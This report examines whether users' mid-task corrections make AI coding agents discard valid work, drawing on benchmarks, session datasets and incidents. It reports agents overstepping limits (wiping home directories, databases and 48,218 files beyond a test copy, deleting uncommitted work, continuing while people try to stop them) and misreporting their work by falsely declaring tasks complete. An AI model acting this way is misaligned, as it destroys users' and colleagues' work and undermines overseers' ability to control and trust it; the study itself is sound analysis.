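# Do mid-task corrections from users make AI agents more destructive?

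## How agents work and what a mid-task correction is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as file editing, shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) or a web browser. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and other people use them to fill in forms, search websites or manage records. A task can take minutes or hours, and users often correct the agent before it finishes by changing or clarifying their instructions. Some users report that a corrected agent discards and redoes more than they asked, losing good work. Others find that the agent carries on as if nobody had corrected it. To judge either complaint, one has to know what information the model has and where the half-finished work is when the correction arrives.

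For example, an online shop might have an order service that answers requests from other programs, including the shop's mobile app. The service's application programming interface (API) defines the requests those programs may send and the format of the replies. A developer asks an agent to let customers filter their orders by date. Halfway through, the agent has written a function that interprets dates and added an index to a shared test database to speed up searches by date. It has also changed the service's reply from a plain list of orders to a list wrapped in extra fields, a format the mobile app cannot read. The developer, who had been rewording an error message in one of the files the agent edited, notices the format change and types, "Keep the existing API."

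### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, passes it messages, runs its tool calls and sets its permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command. The harness runs any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which returns control to the user.

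Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the agent's closing message, which can include hundreds of tool calls. This report does the same from here on, although Anthropic's *Agent loop* uses "turn" for one pass through the cycle. Anthropic's example is a request to fix some failing tests. On the first pass the model runs the tests, and three fail. On the second pass it reads the source file and the test file. On the third it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now succeed, and on the fourth it writes a short closing message. Each step depends on what the previous one returned, so new information can change the agent's course at any pass.

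A correction is added to the history without replacing anything in it. The harness sends that history again with every call to the model, and in Codex each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one. When the model receives "Keep the existing API", the sentence comes at the end of a text that still contains the original request and the edits that changed the reply format. The model has to infer which earlier steps the correction overrides, because nothing in the text marks them.

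### Where a half-finished task lives

A model's context is the text it can currently see, made up of instructions, conversation and tool results. When a session approaches the context's maximum size, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, says that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost this way. The context also holds copies of files the model has read, and a copy goes out of date if the developer later changes the file.

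The files themselves are in the workspace, usually a project folder on the user's machine. Most software projects keep that folder under version control, generally with a program named Git. A few terms from it recur in what follows:

- A **commit** is a recorded snapshot of the project, to which developers can return later.
- An **uncommitted change** is an edit that someone has made since the last commit. It exists in the files, but Git normally has no copy of it. The same goes for a new file that nobody has yet committed.
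- To **revert** a change is to put the earlier content back.

Reverting a commit is less risky than reverting a file to the last commit, because a reverted commit stays in the project's history and can be brought back. When an agent reverts a file, it erases every uncommitted edit in that file, whoever made it. In the order service, the changed reply format and the developer's reworded error message are both uncommitted edits in the same file, so a single command that restores the file would remove the developer's work along with the mistake.

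Some of the task's state is in neither place. The index is in a shared database, and an agent with the right permissions might also have deployed a new version of the service or sent a message to a colleague. A web agent may have posted to a forum or changed a product listing. Each of these changes has to be reversed in its own way, if it can be reversed at all. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, but Anthropic states that snapshots cannot cover actions on databases and deployments. They also leave out file changes that shell commands make and most edits that the user makes by hand, and Anthropic advises against treating them as a substitute for Git. The work in progress is everything the task has changed in any of these places, plus whatever the user has left unsaved or uncommitted.

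Stopping a turn preserves nearly all of this, including the parts the user dislikes. Microsoft's *Get an agent back on track*, a guide to its coding agents, notes that a stop does not undo actions the agent has already completed. If the developer halts the agent in the order service, the date function and the new reply format remain in the files, the index remains in the database, and the conversation remains too. But a stop can disrupt the operation under way, and a command that the harness cuts off may be left half finished.

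The context can then fail to match the actual state of the work. Graika, jif-oai and Traut describe such a case in *fix: prevent repeating interrupted turns*, a change to the source code of Codex. When a user interrupted a turn, Codex had been recording nothing in the conversation, so on the next message the model could not tell that the earlier work had been cut short. It might resume or repeat that work, for instance by opening the same pull request (a proposal to merge code) a second time. The change adds a hidden note to the history with instructions not to continue the interrupted work unless the user asks, and to check the current state before retrying, because commands may have partly run. When an agent duplicates or disturbs work after a stop, the cause may therefore be what its harness left out of the context rather than the wording of the correction.

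Context and workspace are separate, so a user can discard one and keep the other. People say "start over" to mean either restarting the conversation or restarting the work. Restarting the conversation gives the model a fresh context and leaves the files alone; Microsoft notes that opening a new chat does not remove saved files. Restarting the work means throwing away what the agent has produced and making it again.

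### Kinds of correction

A mid-task correction is a user's message or edit, made after work has begun, that changes what the agent should do or how. Researchers have classified these in two ways. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of interrupted web tasks, classifies messages by whether they add something the original request left out, revise something it got wrong, or retract a detail. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of recorded coding sessions, classifies messages by how they respond to what the agent has just produced. The labels are correction, rejection and failure report, together called "pushback". Neither scheme has a separate label for a bare "undo that", or for a user who fixes the files without writing anything.

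| Kind | What the user does | Example from the order service |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Supplies a requirement the request left out | "Let them filter by delivery status as well." |
| Revision | Replaces a mistaken detail | "I meant the delivery date, not the order date." |
| Retraction | Drops a requirement | "Forget about time zones." |
| Rejection of an approach | Keeps the goal and refuses the method | "Don't load every order first. Filter in the database." |
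| Failure report | Describes a fault and leaves the remedy open | "December orders don't show up." |
| Bare stop or undo | Halts or reverses, with no new instruction | "Stop." "Undo that." |
| Direct edit | Changes the files | The developer restores the plain list by hand. |

"Keep the existing API" is an addition under the first scheme, since the original request never mentioned the API, but under the second it is a correction of something the agent did. Although it only adds a requirement, it makes one finished edit wrong while leaving the date function and the index usable. The type of message therefore doesn't reliably predict how much work must be discarded. A revision may change only one line, and an added requirement can invalidate a whole design. This limits what some experiments can establish. Zou and colleagues specify that their interruptions do not reset the agent or the web environment,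 or invalidate progress already made, whereas the developer's message in the order service does invalidate some progress.

A bare "undo that" is harder to act on than it looks, because it leaves the extent of the undoing open. It might cover the last edit, everything since the last message, or the database index as well. Software that offers undo as a button has to settle the question, and products settle it differently:

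- In Microsoft's editor VS Code, a user who edits an earlier request and sends it again causes the editor to revert the file changes from that request and from every later one, according to Microsoft.
- Claude Code has a menu from which the user can restore the files, the conversation or both, as Anthropic describes.
- Codex has a "rollback" operation that, in OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, removes recent turns from the model's context.

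When the user types the words instead, the agent has no such boundary and must choose one.

With a direct edit, the model receives no message from the user. If the developer restores the plain list by hand, the context still contains the agent's version of the file, and the agent could put the wrapped list back because it has no record of the developer's change. Claude Code reduces this risk because, according to Anthropic, its harness automatically adds a note to the conversation when a file the model read earlier has changed on disk. The note doesn't include the user's reason for the change.

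### Interrupting a run and replying after it

Corrections also differ in when they arrive. An interruption is a correction or stop signal that reaches the agent's software while the agent is still acting. A reply starts a new turn after the agent has ended its previous one. Replies were much more common in the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, where users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46%.

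A user can interrupt an agent without stopping it by steering, which means sending a message into the running turn. GitHub's *Steering and queueing*, a manual for developers who build on its Copilot agent, describes how this works. The harness holds the message until just before its next call to the model, then inserts it as a new user message. If a tool call is under way, that call finishes first. If the turn ends before the harness can insert the message, the message moves to the front of the queue for the next turn. In GitHub's example, which is similar to the order service, the user tells an agent that is reworking a database layer to keep compatibility with the first version of the API.

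By default, that software holds a message sent to a busy agent until the whole turn is over, and the agent meanwhile keeps working from the old instruction. Steering happens only if the developer's program asks for immediate delivery. In Claude Code, a message typed during a tool call reaches the model within the same turn, as soon as the running calls finish, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. Pressing Escape cancels the running call. A third key sends the message at once and, if possible, moves the running command into the background, where it continues. A developer who uses that key while the agent is altering a database delivers the correction without stopping the alteration. When an agent appears to ignore a correction, it is therefore worth first checking whether the model had received it.

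Microsoft recommends steering the agent when its current actions are safe but mistaken, and stopping it when its next action might be destructive. It also recommends correcting early, saying this preserves useful work and leaves less to review or undo. This is sensible advice, though Microsoft gives no measurements to support it, and an early correction can arrive while the files are inconsistent with each other. If the developer interrupts just after the agent has changed the reply format, for example, the code produces the new format while the existing tests still expect the old one. Some of those failing tests are the best available record of how the API should behave. If the developer waits for the turn to end, the agent may have rewritten the tests and documentation to match its new format. The files would then be consistent, but the correction would have more to change.

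## What it would mean for a correction to make an agent more destructive

When the developer of the order service types "Keep the existing API", the agent has to discard the new reply format. That is a **necessary loss**, because the correction makes the format wrong. Discarding the date function or the database index as well would be an **unnecessary loss**, because both are still valid after the correction. Most corrections of finished work involve some necessary loss, so a large deletion alone doesn't show that an agent made a mistake.

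### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent has written 400 lines of code in eight files. The same folder holds 60 lines that the user wrote by hand, and nobody has committed any of the 460. The user then sends a correction that makes 40 of the agent's lines wrong. The other 420 lines, including all 60 of the user's, remain valid. Agent A edits the 40 lines. Agent B rewrites 180 of its own lines, including the 40. Agent C resets the whole folder to the last commit, deletes the new files and begins again.

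| | Lines discarded | Necessary loss | Unnecessary loss | Share of valid lines lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent B | 180 | 40 | 140 | 33% |
| Agent C | 460 | 40 | 420 (360 the agent's, 60 the user's) | 100% |

Subtracting 40 from each agent's total gives its unnecessary loss only because all three agents discard every wrong line. An agent that discarded 40 valid lines and kept the wrong ones would have the same total as Agent A, but an unnecessary loss of 40.

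Lines are also a crude unit. If Agent B's new versions of the 140 valid lines behave exactly like the old ones, the user has lost no functionality but has 140 more lines to review. One alternative is to count the behaviours that stop working. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly retested features that agents had already got working, and 11.4% of those features failed a later check. But tests only detect failures in the behaviours they cover. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent removed an interface that a collaborator had just added to the project, and all 39 of the task's original tests still passed.

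A measure of loss needs to be paired with a measure of progress, because an agent can avoid losing anything by doing nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how well models avoid overwriting a user's changes, and separately how often they do so while also finishing the task. Agents can also preserve too much. *SWE-Touch* (2026) is a benchmark that inserts user edits while an agent is working, and some of those edits conflict with the task. Among the audited runs that failed with a conflicting edit but succeeded without it, 63.3% ended with the conflicting code still in place, which a score for preservation alone would count as a success.

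### Recoverable and unrecoverable loss

A loss is recoverable if a copy of the work survives and someone can restore it. Agent B's 140 lines probably survive in the conversation or in the harness's snapshots, and the model could write them again. The user's 60 lines may exist nowhere else. Agent C discards 420 valid lines, of which 360 would take time to restore and the user's 60 may be permanently lost.

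Ordinary commands can do this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) names `git reset --hard`, which returns every file Git tracks to the last commit, and `git clean -xfd`, which deletes the files Git doesn't track. It warns that a request as mild as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of failures between people and AI systems, describes a more extreme case in which Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted the user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts at recovery largely failed.

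Whether a loss is recoverable depends on the system the agent runs on as well as the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. A study that counts only permanent losses is therefore partly measuring the safeguards, because a deletion that the user can reject on this file system could be permanent on another.

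### The claim in five premises

The claim that corrections make agents more destructive combines five premises:

1. When the correction arrives, there is valid work that it does not touch.
2. The agent changes course in response.
3. In changing course, the agent discards more than the correction invalidates.
4. It discards more valid work than it would have without the correction, or with the full instruction from the start.
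5. Some of the loss is unrecoverable or falls on someone else's work.

Anyone with a recording of a session and its files can check the first three. The first is false if the correction overturns the design that all the work rests on, and the second is false if the agent carries on as before. The third is true of Agents B and C but not of Agent A. The survival rate of agent-written code in a project can't show whether the third is true, because it doesn't separate necessary loss from unnecessary loss.

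The clearest evidence for the third premise comes from false complaints. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts each run from work verified as correct, then sends the agent a message blaming that work for a later fault. Because the work is correct, all the damage that follows is unnecessary. In one task, the message blames a website's security certificate setting. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, recognised that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Across 14 models, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7.

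Those rates show that a complaint alone can make an agent discard good work. They don't carry over to ordinary corrections, which are often right and usually indicate what should change. Mid-task corrections do concern work the agent has just done, though. Mao and colleagues found that agents used evidence to resist the accusation about seven percentage points less often when they had just done the work themselves than when they had inherited it, but the average damage was about the same.

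The fifth premise determines how serious the loss is. If Agent B would have kept its 140 valid lines without the correction, the first four premises hold for it, and the user has lost some time. Agent C may have destroyed the only copy of the user's work. In the order service, an agent that deleted the shared test database would also harm colleagues who had no part in the conversation.

### Why the fourth premise needs a matched comparison

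Agents discard good work without any correction. *Coherence Collapse* (2026), a study of failed coding runs, describes one in which the model Qwen3-32B wrote an edit that passed the tests, then deleted it and put a faulty version in its place. No user had intervened. Suppose that Agent B, left alone, would have rewritten 100 of the 420 valid lines in the course of its own revisions. The correction then added 40 lines of loss, not 140. In general:

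*effect of the correction = valid work lost with it − valid work lost without it*

Both terms have to count losses from the same body of work, the part that is valid whether or not the correction arrives.

Comparing corrected sessions with uncorrected ones is not a reliable way to estimate the effect of corrections, because the sessions differ in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 Claude Code sessions and finds that people interrupt more as tasks become more complex. Complex tasks probably go wrong more often too, so corrected sessions would contain more damage even if corrections had no effect. Task difficulty is a confounder, which means it influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect.

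A confounder can reverse a result as well as exaggerate it. Earlier studies had linked longer runs with failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks, and found that failed runs tended to be shorter than successful runs at the same task. This comparison also has a weakness, because the runs at each task came from different agents, and better agents may work for longer.

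Longer sessions also give more chances for damage. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had models make long series of document edits. Even the best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. If that damage built up at a constant rate, each interaction would corrupt about 1.4% of what was still intact, and a session of 10 interactions would corrupt about 13% of the content. Someone who compared the 10- and 20-interaction sessions and noticed more corrections in the longer one could easily blame the corrections for the extra damage.

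The steps the agent took before the correction must be the same in both runs being compared. However, any extra steps it took because of the correction are part of the correction's effect, so removing them from the comparison would hide some of that effect. A destructive action can also cause a correction, as when a user objects because the agent has just deleted a file.

### Choosing the comparison

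Researchers who train agents to avoid side effects need a baseline to compare the agent's results with. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers three: the state of the world at the start, the state it would have reached if the agent had never acted, and a version of that second state that branches off at each step instead of at the start. The starting state is a poor choice when other people are also making changes, because their changes are counted as the agent's. For a correction, the useful baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had kept working from the moment the message arrived, but without receiving it.

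Huang and colleagues come close to this design. They run an agent partway through a coding task, save its conversation and files, and resume twice from that point, once undisturbed and once with a change to something such as a reviewer's feedback, the task's goal or a colleague's code. Because both continuations start from the same point, task difficulty and the length of the earlier work cannot explain a difference between them. All 17 systems did worse after the change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of changed ones.

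This is strong evidence that agents handle mid-task changes badly, but it doesn't measure how much work they destroy. A run succeeds after a change only if the agent finishes the task, preserves what is still valid and checks the current state before editing. In one of the feedback cases, the agent made the change the reviewer wanted but failed because it had also edited a test file outside the permitted scope. Many of the changes, such as expired tool sessions and out-of-date test results, are not corrections.

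The two continuations can also differ by chance, because a model may respond differently to the same text. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same final requirements, either directly or through one of four histories of repetitions and revisions. Average success was 78.8% with the direct version and 78.7% with the histories, but these averages concealed variation between individual runs. In 35 of 100 matched sets where the agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one of the four histories. Some of those agents might also have failed on a second attempt at the direct version, so a good test of the fourth premise would run each continuation many times. The agents read the whole history before they began coding, so they had no work in progress to lose.

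Recorded sessions could provide more realistic starting points. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model and had the new model write a new final reply, so that it could compare the two models on the same histories. Researchers could use this method to compare two messages instead of two models, if they could also restore the files to their state at the time.

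Another comparison, between a corrected agent and one that had the full instruction from the start, tests whether the user would have done better to specify everything in advance. Feng and colleagues tested 12 models on 61 tasks, keeping the starting code and final checks the same. The models completed 40.3% of tasks when they received the whole specification at once, 51.6% when requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. This counts against the idea that corrections generally ruin the finished product. However, the models had more attempts in the staged versions, and reporting failures increased the amount of text they processed by 47.2%, which may explain some of the gain. The finding that 11.4% of working features later failed comes only from the corrected runs, so it doesn't show whether a full specification would have prevented those failures.

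An earlier chat experiment had the opposite result. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that models became much less reliable when an instruction was split across as few as two messages. Coding agents can run and inspect their work between messages, which may be why gradual instructions hurt them less.

### Hard cases

**A user asks for a rewrite.** Baumann and colleagues give an example of a user who reverted the agent's committed work and demanded a completely different approach. If the user in the worked example did this, the request would invalidate all 400 of the agent's lines. Losing those lines in Agent C's reset would then be necessary, but losing the user's 60 lines would not, because asking an agent to redo its own work doesn't give it permission to delete the user's. Tests are harder to classify, because those the agent wrote for the rejected version remain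 valid if they describe behaviour the user still wants.

**The agent tidies up its own failed attempt.** After a correction, an agent may delete a function that only the rejected code used. Comparing the files before and after will show a deletion, but the loss is necessary because the function no longer has a purpose. Deleting temporary files that the agent made after the correction doesn't count as loss, since they didn't exist when the correction arrived. A deletion is unnecessary if something still needs the code, and agents can misjudge this. In *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which agents have to remove obsolete code, they sometimes kept obsolete code and deleted code that the program required. In one task, the model Kimi deleted a required interface and wrote a test to confirm that it was gone. The new test passed, but a test file that had worked before now failed. This loss was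 unnecessary, even though the agent had instructions to clean up.

**Damage follows because the agent ignored the correction.** Suppose the developer of the order service types "Leave the database alone", and the agent carries on and deletes a table. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* includes similar cases where agents kept acting while people were trying to stop them. The damage comes after the correction, but the agent has not changed course, so the second premise is false. A matched comparison also shows that the correction had no effect, because the agent would have deleted the table without it. If the developer then sends an angrier message and the agent responds by resetting the whole folder, that message needs its own comparison, starting when it arrived.

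## What recorded sessions and public incidents show

Hundreds of developers have published recordings of their work with coding agents. Two research groups have analyzed these recordings to measure how often people correct an agent, what happens to its code and how much damage it does. News sites and forums have also reported a series of large accidental deletions. The recordings are good evidence of how common corrections and losses are, but much weaker evidence that corrections cause losses. Most of the best-known deletions have other explanations.

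### How often users push back

Baumann and colleagues built SWE-chat from the coding-agent sessions of developers who had installed Entire.io, an open-source logging tool. The tool saves each session, links it to the resulting commits, and marks which committed lines the agent wrote. It stores these records in the project's Git repository. When a developer publishes that repository on GitHub, the researchers' software finds and copies the records. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with over 229,000 user messages. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code.

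The researchers had so many messages to sort that they used a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to label each one as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these, based on the conversation up to that point. Its labels are rough, matching the final human labels on only 67 of 100 test messages, or 79 when judged only on whether the message was pushback. A larger model matched 74 and 83 but would have cost far more to run. Two researchers who independently labelled the same 90 messages agreed on 89% of them.

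The earlier figures, interruptions in 4.5% of turns and pushback after about 46%, come from the Claude Code sessions. The labeller misclassifies about one message in five, so the pushback rate could be off by many points, but pushback would still be routine. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as when it wrote none, and the rate stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026. If this rate applies to the whole collection, there are roughly 100,000 pushbacks in it. If agents responded to one in a thousand of them by throwing away good work, there would be about 100 such incidents. Those could produce many public complaints, even though most benchmarks would not detect a rate that low.

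Pushback doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake, because the "correction" label also covers users who change the requirements, for instance by deciding to skip the tests after all. Changes of goal were uncommon, though. The researchers had a model classify each user's behaviour over a whole session, and users who redirected the goal midway accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code and 8.0% of the others. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the goal fixed and issues precise corrections to how the agent pursues it. Such corrections should usually leave much of the work valid, so the first of the five premises probably holds in most corrected sessions.

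Interruptions are a partial exception. In an earlier, smaller release of the data, 32% of interrupted turns stopped just after the agent had finished a plan and before it started carrying it out. Rejecting a plan at that point destroys no code, because the agent hasn't written any for it yet.

In the paper's example of a correction, the agent had overlooked a field that an API already offered. The user's correction changed the approach but kept the goal, so presumably only the code that worked around the field the agent had missed became wrong. In the example of a rejection, described earlier, the user demanded a completely different approach. In a third exchange, the agent kept adjusting the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections, and the session scored 10 out of 100 for success.

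### What becomes of the agent's code

Baumann and colleagues measured how much agent-written code developers keep. They replayed the agents' file edits, tagged each new line as the agent's, and compared the result with what the developer finally committed. The table shows what happened to those lines, first for all sessions in which the agent wrote some of the committed code and then for two groups of those sessions. The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.

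| Fate of the agent's lines | All | Person and agent both wrote code | Agent wrote over 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived into a commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Agent overwrote them | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Person deleted them | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Person overwrote them | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

Baumann and colleagues remark that agents typically overwrite their own code when a user objects and tells them to reimplement something before committing it. This is the closest SWE-chat comes to addressing the complaint that corrections make agents destroy their work. But the researchers don't count how many overwrites followed pushback, and a user who asks for a new implementation has usually asked for the old one to be replaced. Even if every overwritten line had been valid and a correction had prompted every overwrite, agents would have discarded only about 8% of their lines this way,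 while people threw out nearly 30%.

The true figure could still be higher, because the method misses some kinds of loss. The replay follows edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools. It would probably miss code that the agent removes with a shell command such as `git reset --hard`, and the table could then count those lines as deleted by people. The table also counts only lines that the agent wrote, so it would omit the 60 lines of the user's own code that Agent C wiped out in the worked example.

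SWE-chat is missing some of the worst sessions, because a log never reaches a commit if the developer abandons everything the agent produced. The logs are also stored in the same repository as the code, so an agent that destroyed the repository could destroy the record of having done so. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much the missing sessions might lower the average success score, which is 73.2 out of 100 in their data. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

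The researchers read the 50 lowest-scoring sessions among those that survived. Most often, these failed because an interruption ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful, or because the agent did work unrelated to the request. Neither is the needless destruction that users complain about, which suggests that such destruction is at least not the usual failure in sessions worth committing.

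### What users object to

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied users' objections in 20,574 sessions, of which 14,789 were exported by developers with the logging tool SpecStory and 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat. Because the study shares data with SWE-chat, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

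The researchers had GPT-5.4 read each session and write up every episode in which the agent failed to do what the developer had asked for or meant. An episode counted only if the developer objected to the failure in the conversation. In a second pass, the model threw out nearly half of these write-ups because the quoted messages didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

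Tang and colleagues sorted the episodes into seven "symptoms". The percentages add up to more than 100 because an episode can have several.

| Symptom | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a stated constraint | 38.3% | Asked for a minimal database change, the agent sets up a full migration |
| Misreading what the developer wants | 27.0% | Asked for pages, it builds endless scrolling |
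| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | It declares all ten tasks complete, and the feature then crashes |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | It adds a test that expects the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | It blames old settings for errors in the current code |
| Doing more than asked | 10.2% | Asked why a slide is in landscape, it changes the slide format |
| Botched commands | 2.9% | It uses syntax that the Windows command line rejects |

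The table can't show how often agents discard valid work after a correction, because none of its seven categories is specific to that failure. Such a case could be counted under broken constraints, misread wishes or doing more than asked, along with many unrelated failures.

The slide example shows that an agent can discard valid work by mistaking a question for a correction. The developer asked, "why is slide 2 showing landscape", and the agent took this as a complaint and changed the document's format. The developer then explained that the whole presentation was supposed to be in landscape. Tang and colleagues found that agents repeatedly treat questions or requests for an explanation as permission to edit.

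Among the episodes with a visible resolution, developers took over from the agent most often when it had done more than they asked, in 13.3% of cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers removed the extra work themselves because clicking an undo button is easier than describing a rollback in a message.

Breakdowns were also much rarer than pushback. Command-line sessions, about 69% of which came from SWE-chat, had roughly one breakdown every 20 turns, while Baumann and colleagues counted pushback after almost every second turn. Different counting rules probably explain much of the gap. One breakdown can include several objections, a user's change of mind isn't a failure by the agent, and the second pass removed many doubtful cases. SWE-chat's 46% pushback rate is therefore likely to badly overestimate how often agents go wrong.

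### How much damage the episodes did

In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost time or trust and the agent did no material harm to the project. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In nearly all the remaining episodes, the severity was impossible to tell.

These reassuring numbers don't show that valid work usually survives. Agent B in the worked example rewrote 140 valid lines without breaking anything. If a developer complained about that, it would most likely count as wasted effort, because the project still worked. The 90.5% may therefore include many of the needless rewrites that users complain about.

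When agents caused damage, 75.8% of it was in the code or the task at hand, such as a build that no longer ran. Another 18.5% affected the wider project, for example when the agent committed work to the wrong branch (a separate line of development in Git). About 2% affected the computer's setup, and 3.6% affected something outside the computer, such as a live database or a cloud service. Only one of the 11 hard-to-reverse cases was in the code or task, while five were in outside systems, four in the wider project and one in the computer's setup. In one of the 11 cases, the agent rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

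Command-line agents did a larger share of their damage outside the code than agents built into an editor. Of the harmful episodes in command-line sessions, 31.0% affected the wider project and 7.8% affected an outside system, compared with 12.7% and 1.6% in editor sessions. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of things command-line agents do, including deployment and calls to other services. The agents and tasks also differed between the two groups, so the interface may not be the cause.

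The figure for severe damage is the least reliable in the study. GPT-5.4 assigned the labels, which matched the experts' verdicts 82% of the time on average but only 64% of the time for severity. The experts themselves had agreed on only 71% of severity labels before discussing them. They checked 100 randomly chosen episodes. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes were labelled hard to reverse, so a sample of that size had about a 7% chance of including even one, and the check can't show whether the model recognises such cases. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they reported that the share of these cases stayed below 2%. That supports the finding that severe damage is rare, but 2% would be nearly 30 times the published figure.

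### Why the recordings leave the fourth premise open

The fourth premise is that the agent discards more valid work than it would have without the correction. Tang and colleagues' episodes can't test this because they include only cases where the developer objected. If an agent wrecked something and the developer repaired it without objecting, it isn't counted, so there are no uncorrected cases for comparison.

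The objection also usually comes after the harm, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect, as in one of the 11 severe cases. A developer wanted customers to be able to log in without a password. The agent changed the settings of Amazon's Cognito service, which held the login accounts, through Terraform, a program that builds cloud systems from a written description. One change replaced the whole collection of accounts, and the developer, in a message full of swearing, told the agent it had destroyed user data. The agent tried again, and the developer then reported an error showing that the new change would have deleted the accounts a second time.

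The complaint came after the first deletion, so it can't have caused it. The second attempt is harder to judge. The agent may simply have carried on as before, in which case the second premise fails. Or the complaint may have set off a hurried repair, and without it the agent would have left the accounts alone. The transcript is compatible with both readings. Deciding between them would take a second run from the same point without the angry message, which a recorded session doesn't include.

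Comparing corrected sessions with uncorrected ones doesn't solve this problem, because episodes cluster in particular projects. Tang and colleagues found that the next session in the same project had at least one episode 51.9% of the time after a session with one, and 33.6% of the time after a session without one. A difficult codebase or a demanding developer may be confounding the comparison.

SWE-chat has the same limitation, since its survival figures describe what happened to the code in sessions as they ran. But Baumann and colleagues note that other researchers have already turned SWE-chat sessions into tasks that an agent can rerun with a simulated user, so a matched comparison based on recorded sessions may be possible.

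### Four publicised deletions

Neither study contains many disasters, so most people know about agents' destructive behavior from the news. Several prominent cases include enough detail to ask whether a user's correction came first.

In December 2025, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes the explanation Claude gave after examining the log. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. `rm -rf` deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. The first three folders listed are ordinary ones, but `~/` is the user's home directory, which holds nearly all of a person's files. Willison doesn't quote the messages that led up to the command, so a correction may have prompted the agent to clear the first three folders, but that wouldn't explain why it included the home directory.

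In July 2026, the investor Matt Shumer wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. A few days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that it had deleted the entire production database that his live service depended on. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex, looked into a handful of such reports. According to his findings, quoted in Willison (2026), the deletions mostly happened when users had given the agent full access to the machine and had switched off both the sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files, and the automatic review of risky actions. The agent tried to reuse `$HOME`, a variable that holds the location of the home directory, as the name of a temporary folder, and deleted the real home directory by mistake.

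That account doesn't involve a correction. It is also incomplete, because deleting a home directory wouldn't normally destroy a production database, which is usually on another machine. According to the news report *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, Lemos had also been using full access mode. That explains why nothing stopped the deletion, but what prompted it remains unclear.

The September 2026 case is the clearest example of a misread path. A developer had asked Claude Code to repair software that analyses past stock-option prices, and the work included rebuilding a test environment. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the test environment contained junctions, Windows entries that look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as real folders, followed them into the live project and deleted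 what it found there. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that 48,218 files were lost in 103 seconds.

The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that its history couldn't be recovered. Committing work protects it if an agent reverts a file, but not if the agent deletes the repository, unless there is a copy elsewhere. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to modify only a test copy. That instruction set the right limit, but the agent went past it because it misjudged where the test copy ended. The agent could have made the same mistake whether the instruction came at the start of the task or halfway through.

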